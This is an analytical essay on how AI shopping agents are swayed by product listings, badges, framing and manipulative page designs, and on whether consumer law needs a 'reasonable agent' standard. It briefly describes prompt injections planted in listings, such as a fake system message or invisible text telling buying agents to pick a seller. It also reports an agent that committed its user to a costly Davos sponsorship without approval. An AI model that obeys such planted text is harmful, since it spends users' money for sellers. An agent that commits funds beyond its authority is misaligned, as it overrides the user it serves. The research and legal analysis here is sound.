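A listing can influence an agent without any trick in the page's design. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock store that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

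The researchers analysed the choices with a standard model from economics, in which each product *j* has a score *U<sub>j</sub>* that adds up the effects of its features. The probability that the agent chooses the product is

P(*j*) = e<sup>*U<sub>j</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> e<sup>*U<sub>k</sub>*</sup>,

where the sum covers all eight products. If a feature adds *β* to a product's score, it multiplies the odds of the agent choosing that product by e<sup>*β*</sup>. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge had a *β* of 1.06, so it multiplied the odds by about 2.9. A product that the agent had chosen 10% of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. The badge raises the odds to 0.32, which is a probability of 24%.

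The same badge raised a 10% chance of a product being chosen to 20% for GPT-4.1 and 43% for Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered a 10% chance to between 8% and 9%, while a rating a tenth of a star higher raised it to between 15% and 20%. An "Only 2 Remaining" notice had no detectable effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini slightly less likely to choose the product.

Position strongly affected which products the agents chose, though it was random and so carried no information about quality. Claude chose a product about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, and Gemini favoured the right. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still favoured some positions when they received the products as a plain text list. The agents were less likely to choose a product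 labelled "Sponsored", even though they favoured the prominent positions that sponsorship usually buys.

The agents also made mistakes when nobody was trying to influence them. In one test, a single product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical alternatives, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose a different product 29% of the time. Experiments on agents therefore need a control condition as much as copy tests do.

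Sellers can exploit these preferences without lying. Allouah and colleagues asked a second AI system to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing any features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The others raised the product's share of purchases by 9 to 24 percentage points.

### How much extra will an agent pay for a sentence?

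If a claim leads an agent to choose a product every time, the choice rate can't show whether the claim was barely enough to sway the agent or would have outweighed a much higher price. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) solved this by measuring each claim's effect in money. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. That price increase is what the sentence is worth to the model. They ran 113,472 trials on seven language models, switching the order of the products and which one carried the sentence.

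The table gives the results for three of the models choosing headphones.

| Added sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9% | 1.8% | 13.4% |
| "#1" best-selling model, over 100,000 customers | 21.4% | 8.0% | 15.1% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% | 1.6% | 14.0% |
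| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% | 0% or less | 0% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the rival's listing: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% | 7.6% | 0% |
| A note about a printed serial number | 2.0% | 0% or less | 0% |

At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose a product with the sentence about 10,000 customers, and almost always chose one with the sentence about a serial number. But on a $130 pair of headphones, it would pay about $17 extra for the first sentence and less than $3 extra for the second. A simple choice test would have made the two sentences look equally persuasive.

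The percentages depend on how strongly price affects an AI model's choices, as well as on how strongly the claim does. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, the price of a sentence is *g*\* = *δ*/*λ*, where *δ* is the sentence's pull and *λ* is the AI model's sensitivity to price. Claude Sonnet favored the product with the expert recommendation when prices were equal but stopped choosing it once it cost slightly more. Amazon's Nova Micro went on choosing some products at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the difference was 10%, so its choices don't show that the sentences were especially persuasive.

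GPT-4o did respond to the meaning of the sentences. A recommendation from "audio experts" raised the price it would pay for a coffee machine by only 1.9%, while one from "coffee experts" raised it by 21.6%. If the recommendation is true, paying more for the product is reasonable. It is much harder to defend paying 22% more because a seller writes that nine in ten buyers keep a product instead of that one in ten returns it, since both sentences state the same fact in different words.

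These results suggest that GPT-4o would mostly ignore "The world's best purifier" and "Only 2 left" in the purifier listing. A vague claim that people love the product was worth 1.1%, and the stock notice was worth little more. "9 in 10 customers recommend it" looks more dangerous, because it resembles the lines that influenced GPT-4o most. The exact numbers are less reliable than the ranking, because each result comes from six pairs of products, and the value of the 10,000-customer claim ranged from 10% for one pair to over 26% for another.

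Stock notices had a weak effect on agents, while urgency in DECEPTICON worked on them at least half the time. Buecheler and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues only added a short notice to a listing, whereas DECEPTICON's urgency patterns also included countdown timers and pop-ups with a button to buy a particular product. The button may matter more than the shortage because it gives the agent something to do.

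### When sellers have agents too

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents represent both sides. The buyers' agents look for a restaurant or a contractor that meets a customer's requirements, and the businesses' agents answer questions and propose a price. The researchers generated all the customers and businesses, up to 100 of one and 300 of the other, so they could calculate the best possible deal for each customer. A customer's benefit from a deal is

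*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is the value of having the whole request met, *P* is the price, and *F* is 1 if the deal includes everything the customer required and 0 if it lacks anything. A restaurant without the required outdoor seating is therefore worth nothing to the customer, however cheap its tacos are.

When the customers' agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit for customers. But agents did worse when an ordinary search returned more businesses. Going from three search results to 100 reduced the total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

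Agents also strongly favoured the first proposal they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made a quick response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a good offer. A seller can exploit this just by answering first, without misleading anyone. People can be hasty too, but a business would usually need an agent to reply to every human customer within a second of their enquiry.

Bansal and colleagues also wrote dishonest descriptions for some businesses, with fake Michelin and James Beard honours, a false claim of 50,000 satisfied customers, and warnings about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, such as a fake system message telling customers' agents to always choose the business. The honours and customer numbers resemble the endorsements and popularity claims in the headphone experiment, except that here they are false.

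### Influence by true claims and belief in false ones

That difference limits what the pricing experiments can show about deception. Buecheler and colleagues treated every sentence as true of the product and gave the models no way to check. Allouah and colleagues assigned badges at random, but an agent looking at the page had no reason to suspect this. A model that pays more for a best-seller in these conditions is responding to the only evidence it has. It may be giving that evidence too much weight, but it hasn't missed any sign of deception.

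An experiment on gullibility needs at least three versions of the page. One has no claim, one has a true claim, and one has a false claim that the agent could expose by looking elsewhere, such as at the store's sales figures. Suppose an agent chooses a product 50% of the time without a popularity claim and 80% of the time when the claim is true. If it chooses the product 78% of the time when the sales figures contradict the claim, it is hardly checking. If the rate falls to 52%, it is catching almost all the false claims. A test with only the first two versions would show the same 30-point effect in either case.

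A developer who trained an agent on that 30-point effect alone would teach it to ignore popularity, including genuine popularity.

Some tests do use false claims. The fake-deal test that Manic reported is closer to a measure of deception than any of the price premiums. DECEPTICON also includes false claims, such as the air fryer's fake discount, but its totals combine them with hidden extras and obstacles.

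### Where people and agents differ

The next table lists influences with evidence about both people and agents, and influences that could affect only one of them. Percentages are the share who fell for the tactic.

| Influence | People | Agents | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid extras selected in advance | About 55% | 50–87% | Both |
| Extra fees that appear only after a click | 82% | 85–92% | Both |
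| Position in a list of products | Affects choices | Up to a fivefold difference | Both |
| Fake popularity (DECEPTICON) | 18% | 60–94% | Agents |
| Buttons behind an open pop-up | Out of reach | One agent clicked "donate now" | Agents only |
| Hidden instructions to AI readers | Invisible | Can redirect an agent | Agents only |
| A short low-stock notice | Raises purchases | Little or no effect | People |
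| A refusal button that shames the user | 15% | 3–17% | Few of either |
| A more prominent button for the paid option | 0% | 0–5% | Neither |

The evidence on how stock notices affect people comes from Koh and Seah, who found, according to Guo and colleagues, that false low-stock messages and countdown timers increased purchases, especially among older consumers. For the effect of position, Allouah and colleagues cite earlier research on people. None of these studies gave people and agents the same test of these influences, so the comparison in those two rows is rougher than in the rows with percentages for both.

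People and agents often miss the same things for different reasons. Participants in SusBench said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex and rarely read them, which explains how they could miss a ticked box or misread a double negative. Agents read the text, but they seem to miss the ticked box because unticking it isn't part of the task. Some can explain a double negative correctly and then click the wrong button.

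The reflex also protects people. One participant said their instinct was to close anything that popped up, even if it was good for them. Years of bad experiences have taught shoppers to ignore some kinds of message. An agent may instead treat the same message as information about the product, as Gemini did with the air fryer. This helps the agent if the message is true, but misleads it if a seller made the message up.

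### Do the results apply to newer models?

These experiments mostly used models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 family. Even *A Cue's Hidden Price*, from 2026, used GPT-4o for its most detailed results. It also tested Jev, a newer kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Most of the sentences had little effect on Jev's choices. The expert recommendation offset a price increase of only 1.5%, but describing a product as the "#1" best-seller with 100,000 customers offset an increase of 15.4%.

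Simple mistakes have become rarer. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to choose it in over 63% of trials and GPT-4o in over 25%. GPT-4.1 missed slightly lower prices about 9% of the time.

Preferences are less predictable. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's favourite position moved from the bottom row to the top and its purchases shifted substantially between products, although no seller had changed anything. A percentage measured on one version of a model is therefore a poor guide to the next version, even when both have the same name.

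## Is a "reasonable agent" standard coherent?

A reasonable agent standard would judge a sales practice by its likely effect on a hypothetical competent AI agent. It would replace the shopper in the reasonable consumer standard with software, but that standard serves a different purpose from one for training agents.

The reasonable consumer standard determines what a seller may say. Real buyers don't have to be as careful as this hypothetical consumer, so someone who buys a purifier without reading anything breaks no rule. A training standard instead sets how alert a buyer's agent should be, and the developer changes the agent if it falls short.

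When judges in the 1940s assumed that buyers of face cream were credulous, they made the law stricter for sellers, which protected buyers. But if a developer made the same assumption about a reasonable agent and trained one to match, the agent would leave its user exposed to deception.

Courts already apply the reasonable person standard both to people who cause harm and to people who are deceived. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land and, when his neighbour repeatedly warned him about fire, said he would chance it. The court held him to the care of a reasonable person, however poor his own judgement was. Foolishness is therefore no excuse in negligence law for the person who causes harm. In deception law, the reasonable person stands for the audience, so a foolish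 victim may lose protection. A shopping agent can be in either position, because it can be careless with its user's money or be the target of a seller's trick.

### Three readings

"Reasonable agent" could refer to any of these:

- *The typical agent:* what AI agents in common use would conclude from the seller's material.
- *The competent agent:* what a capable and careful agent ought to conclude.
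- *The informed user:* what the user would have concluded with full information.

Suppose most agents copy "Removes 99.9% of particles" into their summaries as though the figure applied to a bedroom. An agent that does the same is reasonable if "reasonable" means typical. A competent agent would look for the test conditions, find that the test used a small chamber, and tell the user that the figure is weak evidence. An informed user might not mind, because the purifier is for a tiny study and would clean it well enough.

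In ordinary use, what counts as "reasonable" tends to fall between the average and the ideal. Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether the word means what is common or what is good, and Tobia (2018), in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*, tested how people use it. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at 17 weeks, the ideal delay at 7 and the reasonable delay at 10. They put the average time a buyer has to return a product at 4 weeks, the ideal at 6 and the reasonable at 5. Tobia found the same pattern for loan interest rates, lawyers' fees and the number of loud events on a football field in a residential neighbourhood. The average and the ideal together predicted people's judgments of what is reasonable better than either did alone. Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, adds that recent studies count against two rival explanations,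 that people intuitively weigh costs against benefits or that they apply a demanding moral test.

If *A* is the average, *I* the ideal and *w* the weight people give to the ideal, the reasonable amount is

*R* = (1 − *w*)*A* + *wI*.

Tobia's figures imply a weight of 0.7 for trial delays and 0.5 for refunds. The weight varies with the subject, so a developer can't apply either figure to software.

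A mixed standard also rises when developers train agents to meet it. Suppose typical agents check the source of 20% of technical claims, an ideal agent would check 90%, and people give the two equal weight. A reasonable agent would then check 55%. If developers train their agents to do that, 55% becomes the new average, and the reasonable figure rises to 72.5%, then to about 81%. Each round closes half the remaining gap, so the standard approaches the ideal. This doesn't happen with trial delays, because courts don't speed up every time someone says what delay would be reasonable.

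In other experiments, people's judgements of reasonableness depended heavily on how a decision turned out. Someone who knows that an agent lost its user $240 will probably judge the agent's trust in the seller more harshly than someone who sees only the page. A developer who asks people to label an agent's conduct should therefore hide the outcome from them.

### What typical agents conclude

The typical agent is attractive as a standard mainly because researchers can measure its behavior. They can run the agents now in use thousands of times on versions of a page with and without a disputed claim, and they don't need to recruit shoppers.

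However, the typical agent's behavior is a circular training target, because it largely results from how developers already train agents. Developers told to match it would carry on with whatever they are doing. In several experiments, agents usually left paid extras in the basket when the store had preselected them. By this standard, an agent that paid for shipping the user didn't want would be reasonable, and one that removed it would be unusually suspicious.

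The behaviour of human shoppers depends partly on the law too. People may expect "free" to mean free partly because regulators have punished sellers who used the word falsely. But such habits change slowly, and nobody retrains shoppers to match the average. Lawyers also resist treating the average as the standard. Tobia quotes Justice Stephen Breyer of the US Supreme Court, who mocked the idea that a court should picture the statistically average person, "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree". Rane gives the example of texting while driving, which the average person may occasionally do but the reasonable person would not.

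Circularity is much less of a problem when a regulator uses typical agents to judge sellers. The regulator can ask whether a page would mislead today's agents even if those agents later change, and the seller didn't train them.

European consumer lawyers have considered a version of this test. They ask whether courts can apply the EU's average consumer test to AI agents that shop, which some of them call "custobots", or need a separate average custobot test. The answer depends on how agents behave, and the evidence is mixed. In one study, language models showed human-like biases, such as risk aversion and confirmation bias, in half of the experiments and seemed less biased in the other half. The models may have learned these biases from human-written text or from the human feedback that developers use to tune them.

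A more fundamental objection is that agents have no stable persona. How much risk a model takes depends heavily on the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. The same model is in effect two different readers if one user tells it to grab a bargain quickly and another tells it to check everything twice. The average of all agents would then depend on which instructions the researchers happened to choose.

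People are also more careful on some days than on others, and the legal standard allows for this by referring to a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances". A regulator could similarly test each agent as supplied, with default settings and ordinary shopping requests. This seems workable, but the results would describe only particular products, and the regulator would have to repeat the tests after every major update.

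### A claim that misleads one model out of three

Suppose three models handle all agent shopping, with 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, and a seller's claim misleads only the smallest one. The FTC acts when a practice misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", and in its older cases 10% to 15% was enough. If we count only market share, the model with 20% is a significant minority.

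But a model may accept a claim on some runs and reject it on others, and it may reach the same false conclusion without the claim. As in a copy test, the calculation needs a control. If model *i* has a market share of *s<sub>i</sub>*, reaches the false conclusion at rate *p<sub>i</sub>* with the claim and at rate *c<sub>i</sub>* without it, the share of purchases that the claim affects is

*M* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *s<sub>i</sub>*(*p<sub>i</sub>* − *c<sub>i</sub>*).

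The table uses invented rates for the three models.

| Model | Market share | False conclusion with the claim | False conclusion without it | Contribution to *M* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| B | 30% | 3% | 2% | 0.3 points |
| C | 20% | 60% | 10% | 10 points |

The total is 10.3%, which is only just enough by the standard of the older cases. Orders for the product are a better measure of market share than number of users, because they reflect the buyers the claim can harm. If Model C has 20% of users but places only 5% of agents' orders for air purifiers, its contribution falls to 2.5 points. If the seller shows the claim only to visitors using Model C, the relevant figure is 50%, because those users are the whole audience.

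Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, whereas human errors are scattered across a population. If Model C's developer fixes the weakness, *M* drops to almost zero. If an update gives Model A the same weakness, with the same rates as Model C, *M* jumps to about 35%. The verdict on the claim could change twice in a month even if the seller changes nothing. That would be hard on a seller whose honest wording confuses one company's software. A regulator might reasonably give that seller time to rephrase the claim, but a seller who made the claim up doesn't deserve extra time.

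Defining "reasonable" is harder than doing the arithmetic. The seller will argue that Model C was careless, that no reasonable agent would have believed the claim, and that Model C's users therefore don't count. Market shares don't show whether Model C was careless, so someone has to decide what a competent agent would have done before counting the agents that the claim misled.

A simpler approach under existing law is to ask whether the *user* acted reasonably. It is reasonable to rely on a mainstream product with a fifth of the market, even if the product has a weakness that only specialists know about. The users of Model C are then reasonable consumers whom the seller has misled through their agent. A regulator who takes this approach needs evidence about agents but not a reasonable agent standard.

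### What a competent agent ought to conclude

The competent-agent standard avoids the circle because it doesn't depend on what existing agents do. Developers still have to decide what competence requires, and one possible basis is the care that a person would owe in the same role. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, argue that because AI programs lack human intentions, the law should hold them to objective standards of behaviour, which in practice apply to the people and companies that build and use them. They add that substituting an AI agent for a human one shouldn't reduce anyone's duty of care. If a paid personal shopper should have noticed that a "free" trial leads to a $240 charge, a company that supplies an agent for the same job can't excuse the agent for missing the charge on the grounds that it is software.

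Rane makes reasonable behaviour an explicit goal for AI research and separates it from intelligence, so the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. Several of Rane's examples come from contract law, which often depends on how a reasonable person would interpret words. In *Leonard v. Pepsico*, a teenager tried to claim a Harrier jet because a Pepsi commercial had jokingly offered one for reward points, and the court held that no objective person would have taken the offer seriously. In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick*, an employee threatened to leave unless the company renewed his contract. The president told him to "go ahead, you're all right", and the court held that a reasonable person could take this as a renewal. A shopping agent needs both kinds of judgement, to recognise "The world's best purifier" as a boast and to recognise that a photograph of a sleeping child implies something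 about bedrooms.

On other points the human benchmark is too low. A reasonable person doesn't search a page's code for charges or compare six months of prices before buying a kettle, but an agent can do both with little effort. The benchmark also can't be used to decide how an agent should treat white text on a white background, because people never see it. The care of a sensible human buyer is therefore a good minimum for an agent, but the standard of competence also has to reflect what agents can do and how they fail.

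Agents' abilities change with every release, so a "reasonable agent" standard changes too. This is mostly welcome in training, since a developer should expect more of a better model. But the developer must date each version of the standard, because an agent that passed the 2025 version and failed the 2027 version may not have become any worse.

A rising standard would perversely let sellers make more misleading claims. As the best agents improve, a hypothetical competent agent sees through more of these claims, so the law would allow them even though users of older, cheaper or free agents would still lose money. Tobia discusses a similar problem in human cases, where lawyers disagree about whether to adjust the reasonable person for characteristics such as age and ability. Adjusting fully for an agent's ability would make every agent count as reasonable, while not adjusting at all would leave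 the users of weak agents with no protection. Refusing to adjust made sense for the man with the haystack because he had endangered his neighbour, but the user of a weak agent has endangered nobody.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, uses the name "Reasonable Agent Standard" for a different idea, which comes from tort law, the law of compensation for harm. One of the motivating cases involves a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao would require developers to build in four safeguards:

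- Before any high-risk action, the agent describes what it plans to do and gets the user's confirmation.
- When it makes a recommendation, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks, it regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goals.
- The company that controls the agent's logging keeps tamper-evident records of its instructions, actions and approvals.

A court can check whether a product has these features without judging the quality of its reasoning. Yao considers this a major advantage, because most judges and juries lack the machine learning expertise to decide whether an AI system's output was reasonable.

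Yao's standard, however, sets a duty of care for developers and doesn't define which claims are misleading. An agent could have all four safeguards and still trust the purifier's paid reviews. It would cite them as its source and ask the user to confirm the purchase, and the user would confirm it based on the same false belief. The safeguards would limit how much a deceived agent could spend, and the records would help show what went wrong. But a developer would still have to decide when the agent should have doubted the reviews.

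### What the user would have concluded

An agent works for a particular person, so it seems natural to ask what that person would have decided with full information. This approach allows for preferences that others might find odd, such as wanting an Italian purifier.

A seller can't easily apply a personal standard, because one page may have thousands of readers. Some lawyers would still like the law to move towards one. Valentin Jeutner's chapter *The Reasonable Person in the Future* (2024) discusses proposals to use big data to measure everyone against their own standard, which would make the reasonable person standard unnecessary. Advertisers have already moved towards treating people separately. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), Lauren Willis, a law professor at Loyola Law School, warns that a business can now deceive many small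 groups "in slightly different ways". Ceren Canal Aruoba of the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group told the same publication that courts will need more surveys and other data as audiences become smaller. An agent has an easier task than a court, since it serves one user and may know that user's budget, past purchases and instructions.

The agent still needs a model of the user, and the model may be wrong. Suppose the agent infers from past orders that its user cares only about price, so it doesn't mention its suspicion that the seller paid the reviewers. If the user would have cared, they probably won't notice the mistake, because they never learn what the agent left out. A company that earns money from sales also has a motive to let its agent infer preferences that are convenient for the company. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, warns of a related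 danger in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026): an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less well.

"Full information" also needs limits. Someone who knew everything about indoor air might open a window instead of buying anything. A narrower, more useful test is whether this user would have chosen differently if the seller's false statements had been corrected and its important omissions filled in. This is close to the legal idea of materiality, applied to a single buyer.

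Even in this form, the question doesn't settle how hard an agent should look. A fully informed user knows that the seller paid the reviewers, but the agent may have had no way to find out. If the agent were judged only by what the informed user would have decided, it would fail whenever a seller hid something perfectly. A training standard can combine the two readings by requiring the agent to discover what a competent agent would have found, where it would matter to the informed user. The typical agent is a useful baseline, but it shouldn't be the target.

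### Is a shopping agent like a doctor?

Sellers sometimes deal with an expert who chooses on someone else's behalf. The FTC takes this into account when it judges drug advertisements aimed at doctors, and product liability law can go further. Yao explains that a drug company may meet its duty to warn the patient by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, and courts have sometimes applied this rule even when the company also advertised to patients. If agents are like doctors, a seller that gives an agent the full terms in legible text has done enough, and the agent is responsible for explaining them to the user.

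Yao applies the doctrine to lawyers, doctors and other professionals who use AI. If an AI system gives a lawyer adequate information about its sources and uncertainty, the lawyer remains responsible for checking its answers. The human is the expert in that arrangement and the software supplies the information, but the roles are reversed with a shopping agent.

The analogy between doctors and AI agents is weak when it is reversed. Doctors need a licence, have to meet a professional standard and can be sued for malpractice. Patients can't normally get a prescription drug without a doctor, so a warning to doctors reaches someone involved in every sale. An agent needs no licence, and its abilities can change with an update. It might omit a warning from its summary, and the company behind it might profit from the purchase. The same product page also has to inform people who shop without an agent.

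The analogy fits better when a store sends product data directly to the agent's software through a commerce protocol. No shopper sees the data, so it would be odd to ask how a shopper would understand its layout. The seller of the purifier might fulfil its duty to disclose the renewal by putting "$240 after 30 days" in a standard field, as long as the agent's supplier had a duty to show that field to the user before purchase. But this would cover only disclosures. It wouldn't excuse a seller that enters a false price or test result in a data field, just as a drug company doesn't fulfil its duty to warn by lying to doctors.

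### Could sharper agents reduce what sellers owe to people?

A court might reason that sensible consumers use agents, that agents read small print, and that small print is therefore adequate disclosure. The judges in the manuka honey case reasoned similarly when they credited shoppers with knowing how bees behave. If courts credited every shopper with an agent's knowledge, a seller could hide a subscription in pale grey type and argue that any competent software would have found it. Even people who don't trust AI to handle transactions, a majority of adults in the survey Wahba reported, would lose protection.

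Lawmakers face the same choice when they decide what sellers must disclose. They could require less for purchases by agents, which can consult reviews and product tests, but a buyer's protection would then depend on the quality of the buyer's agent. Or they could require more, in a form that software can read, since an agent can sort through detail that would overwhelm a person. The second option is better, and the EU has started to adopt it. Between 2026 and 2030 it is introducing digital product passports for various categories of goods. These are data files about a product's materials, manufacture, repair and recycling.

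Willis objects to relying on agents at all. Bartholomew, one of the law professors who wrote about robot shoppers in The Regulatory Review, told Bloomberg Law that agents could save people from tricks such as "trending now" labels and prices ending in 99 cents. Willis replied that it is the wrong solution to make consumers acquire technology to fight the technology businesses use. "If it's a tech war, the businesses are going to win," she said. She would rather treat the internet as a physical place with a building code that might require, for example, a cancellation button everyone recognises.

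Some evidence supports her view. Allouah and colleagues showed that sellers can already use AI to rewrite their product descriptions to suit an agent's preferences. Large stores may also be able to keep agents out. In 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop its browser agent, Comet, from shopping on Amazon for users, alleging that the software impersonated human users. Rory Van Loo, a law professor at Boston University, criticised Amazon's resistance. He argues that consumer law should follow securities law and labour law in recognising that people need help from third parties, and should ensure that those third parties are able to help and actually do so.

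Willis's argument is strongest against using agents to replace rules on sellers. It gives developers no reason to train less alert agents, and many of the rules she favours would make an agent's work easier, since software can find a standard cancellation button more reliably than a disguised one. Her argument also supports keeping a human standard for what sellers may say to humans. Jeutner's chapter considers proposals to replace the reasonable person with a "reasonable robot". That standard may have merit for judging a robot's conduct, but applying it to a seller's audience would make people's protection depend on how well machines read.

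### Does current law protect a misled agent?

An agent has no money of its own to lose, so the practical question is whether the law protects its user. The agent's purchase may well bind the user. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. They also think someone who uses an AI agent to make contracts shouldn't be able to escape one by claiming not to know what the agent was doing.

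Consumer law already covers many of the false claims that agents encounter. A seller who falsely writes "Only 2 left" on a public page is still subject to the US Federal Trade Commission Act even if the first reader is software. The American and European tests both concern a hypothetical buyer, so it doesn't matter who actually read the page.

Tricks that work only on agents are harder to fit into existing deception law. Suppose a seller uses invisible text to tell AI readers to rank its purifier first. The FTC Act forbids deceptive practices without specifying who must be deceived, but the agency's 1983 test concerns consumers, and no consumer sees the text. The FTC could argue that the seller misled the user through the agent's recommendation. This argument is fairly strong if the user read the recommendation and approved the order, and weaker if the agent bought the purifier on its own.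 The agency could also rely on the Act's ban on unfair practices, which covers substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh. Both arguments are plausible, but it is unclear whether a court would accept either.

UK law has a similar gap. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 covers anything a trader does in promoting or supplying a product to consumers, which is broad enough to include a page that targets agents. But a misleading practice generally has to cause the average consumer to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS calls the application of UK consumer law to such agents "uncertain and untested", partly because no UK legislation explicitly regulates AI. Agents that complete purchases raise a separate problem, according to CMS, because the current framework assumes that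 a human reviews and places the order. CMS also raises the possibility that practices invisible to consumers could be designed to trick their agents. It points out that buyers who receive the wrong item can usually return it for a refund.

The CMA holds that consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. In its March 2026 research, it wrote that the effect on consumers' decisions matters most, however new the technology. A regulator could use this principle against hidden instructions, since they change what the consumer buys. But so far the CMA has directed its practical advice at companies that supply or use agents. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent's actions just as they are for an employee's, and that they can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance does not address a seller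 who misleads a customer's own agent.

The CMA (2026) took the same approach on November 24, 2026, the day Meta launched Muse in the UK, when it said that suppliers must explain an agent's risks and limitations, give people easy control over it, and keep their terms consistent with their marketing. Meta had already changed its terms after discussions with the CMA. The CMA also works on personal agents with the UK's data protection, financial and communications regulators through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On November 16, the DRCF (2026) published a letter to ministers setting out what the four regulators expect of firms that launch such agents.

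EU law has no specific rule against manipulating an agent, but the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, has suggested one. Article 23(a) of its model rules on digital assistants would forbid businesses from designing or running their online interfaces in a way that is likely to interfere significantly with a digital assistant's functions. The wording follows the ban on dark patterns in the EU's Digital Services Act, which protects people's ability to make "free and informed decisions". The drafters referred instead to an assistant's functions, which avoided the question of whether software can decide anything freely.

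Article 23(a) would cover invisible instructions without requiring proof that a human saw them or that the agent believed anything. But because it concerns the interface, it may not cover a false statement in an ordinary product description. Regulators would still need the existing law on misleading practices for that. The article also doesn't specify which digital assistant a court should use as the standard. If a layout confused one badly built agent and no others, the court would have to decide whether to judge it by its effect on the typical agent, a competent agent or the agent that the user relied on.

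The model rules are a proposal and do not bind sellers. The EU could include a similar provision in its planned Digital Fairness Act. For now, a European user whose agent obeyed a seller's hidden text would have to rely on rules written to protect human shoppers.

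## Can sellers or agent makers game the standard?

A seller who learns which listings an agent flags can rewrite the listing without changing the product. Sellers will usually do this because rewriting a listing costs less than improving a product. A detector that works well on today's listings may therefore work badly on the ones sellers write in response to it. The company that makes the agent can also game the standard, because it decides what the agent flags and may earn money from the sellers it judges.

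### A game between a detector and a seller

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game. A player called Jury publishes a classifier, a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. A player called Contestant sees the rule and alters his case whenever acceptance is worth more to him than the alteration costs. Jury tries to choose the rule that will be most accurate after Contestant has responded. In the paper's opening example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better, and uses the number of books to decide whom to admit. Parents respond by filling their attics with books that nobody reads.

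*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a numerical example that fits a shopping agent well. Suppose the agent scores listings from 1 to 100 for apparent honesty, and honest listings are those that score 50 or more before any cosmetic editing. Acceptance is worth $900 to a seller, and editing costs $300 per point. A seller will pay for one or two points but not for three, which would cost the full $900.

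If the agent accepts every listing with at least 50 points, dishonest sellers at 48 and 49 edit their listings to reach 50. If it raises the threshold to 52, the seller at 49 needs three points and gives up, so the agent judges every listing correctly. But honest sellers at 50 and 51 now have to spend $600 and $300 on edits that give buyers no information.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) showed that cautious rules of this kind benefit the institution making the decisions at other people's expense. Research reviewed in *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) also found unfair outcomes when some people can game a rule more easily than others. If a large chain's software can edit listings for $30 a point, a dishonest chain with a score of 23 can afford the 29 points it needs to reach the bar of 52. A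 small honest workshop with a score of 50 still pays $600 to reach it.

Braverman and Garg propose making acceptance partly random. The agent could accept a third of listings scoring 49, two-thirds of those scoring 50 and all of them from 51 up. Each extra point then raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is worth $300, exactly what the point costs. Nobody gains by editing, though the agent makes some mistakes at 49 and 50. The arrangement is also unstable, because once sellers stop editing, the agent would be more accurate with a firm bar at 50, and if it switches back, the editing resumes. Randomizing the checking seems more practical. If the agent investigates the evidence behind a few unpredictable claims on each page, sellers have less reason to polish any particular one.

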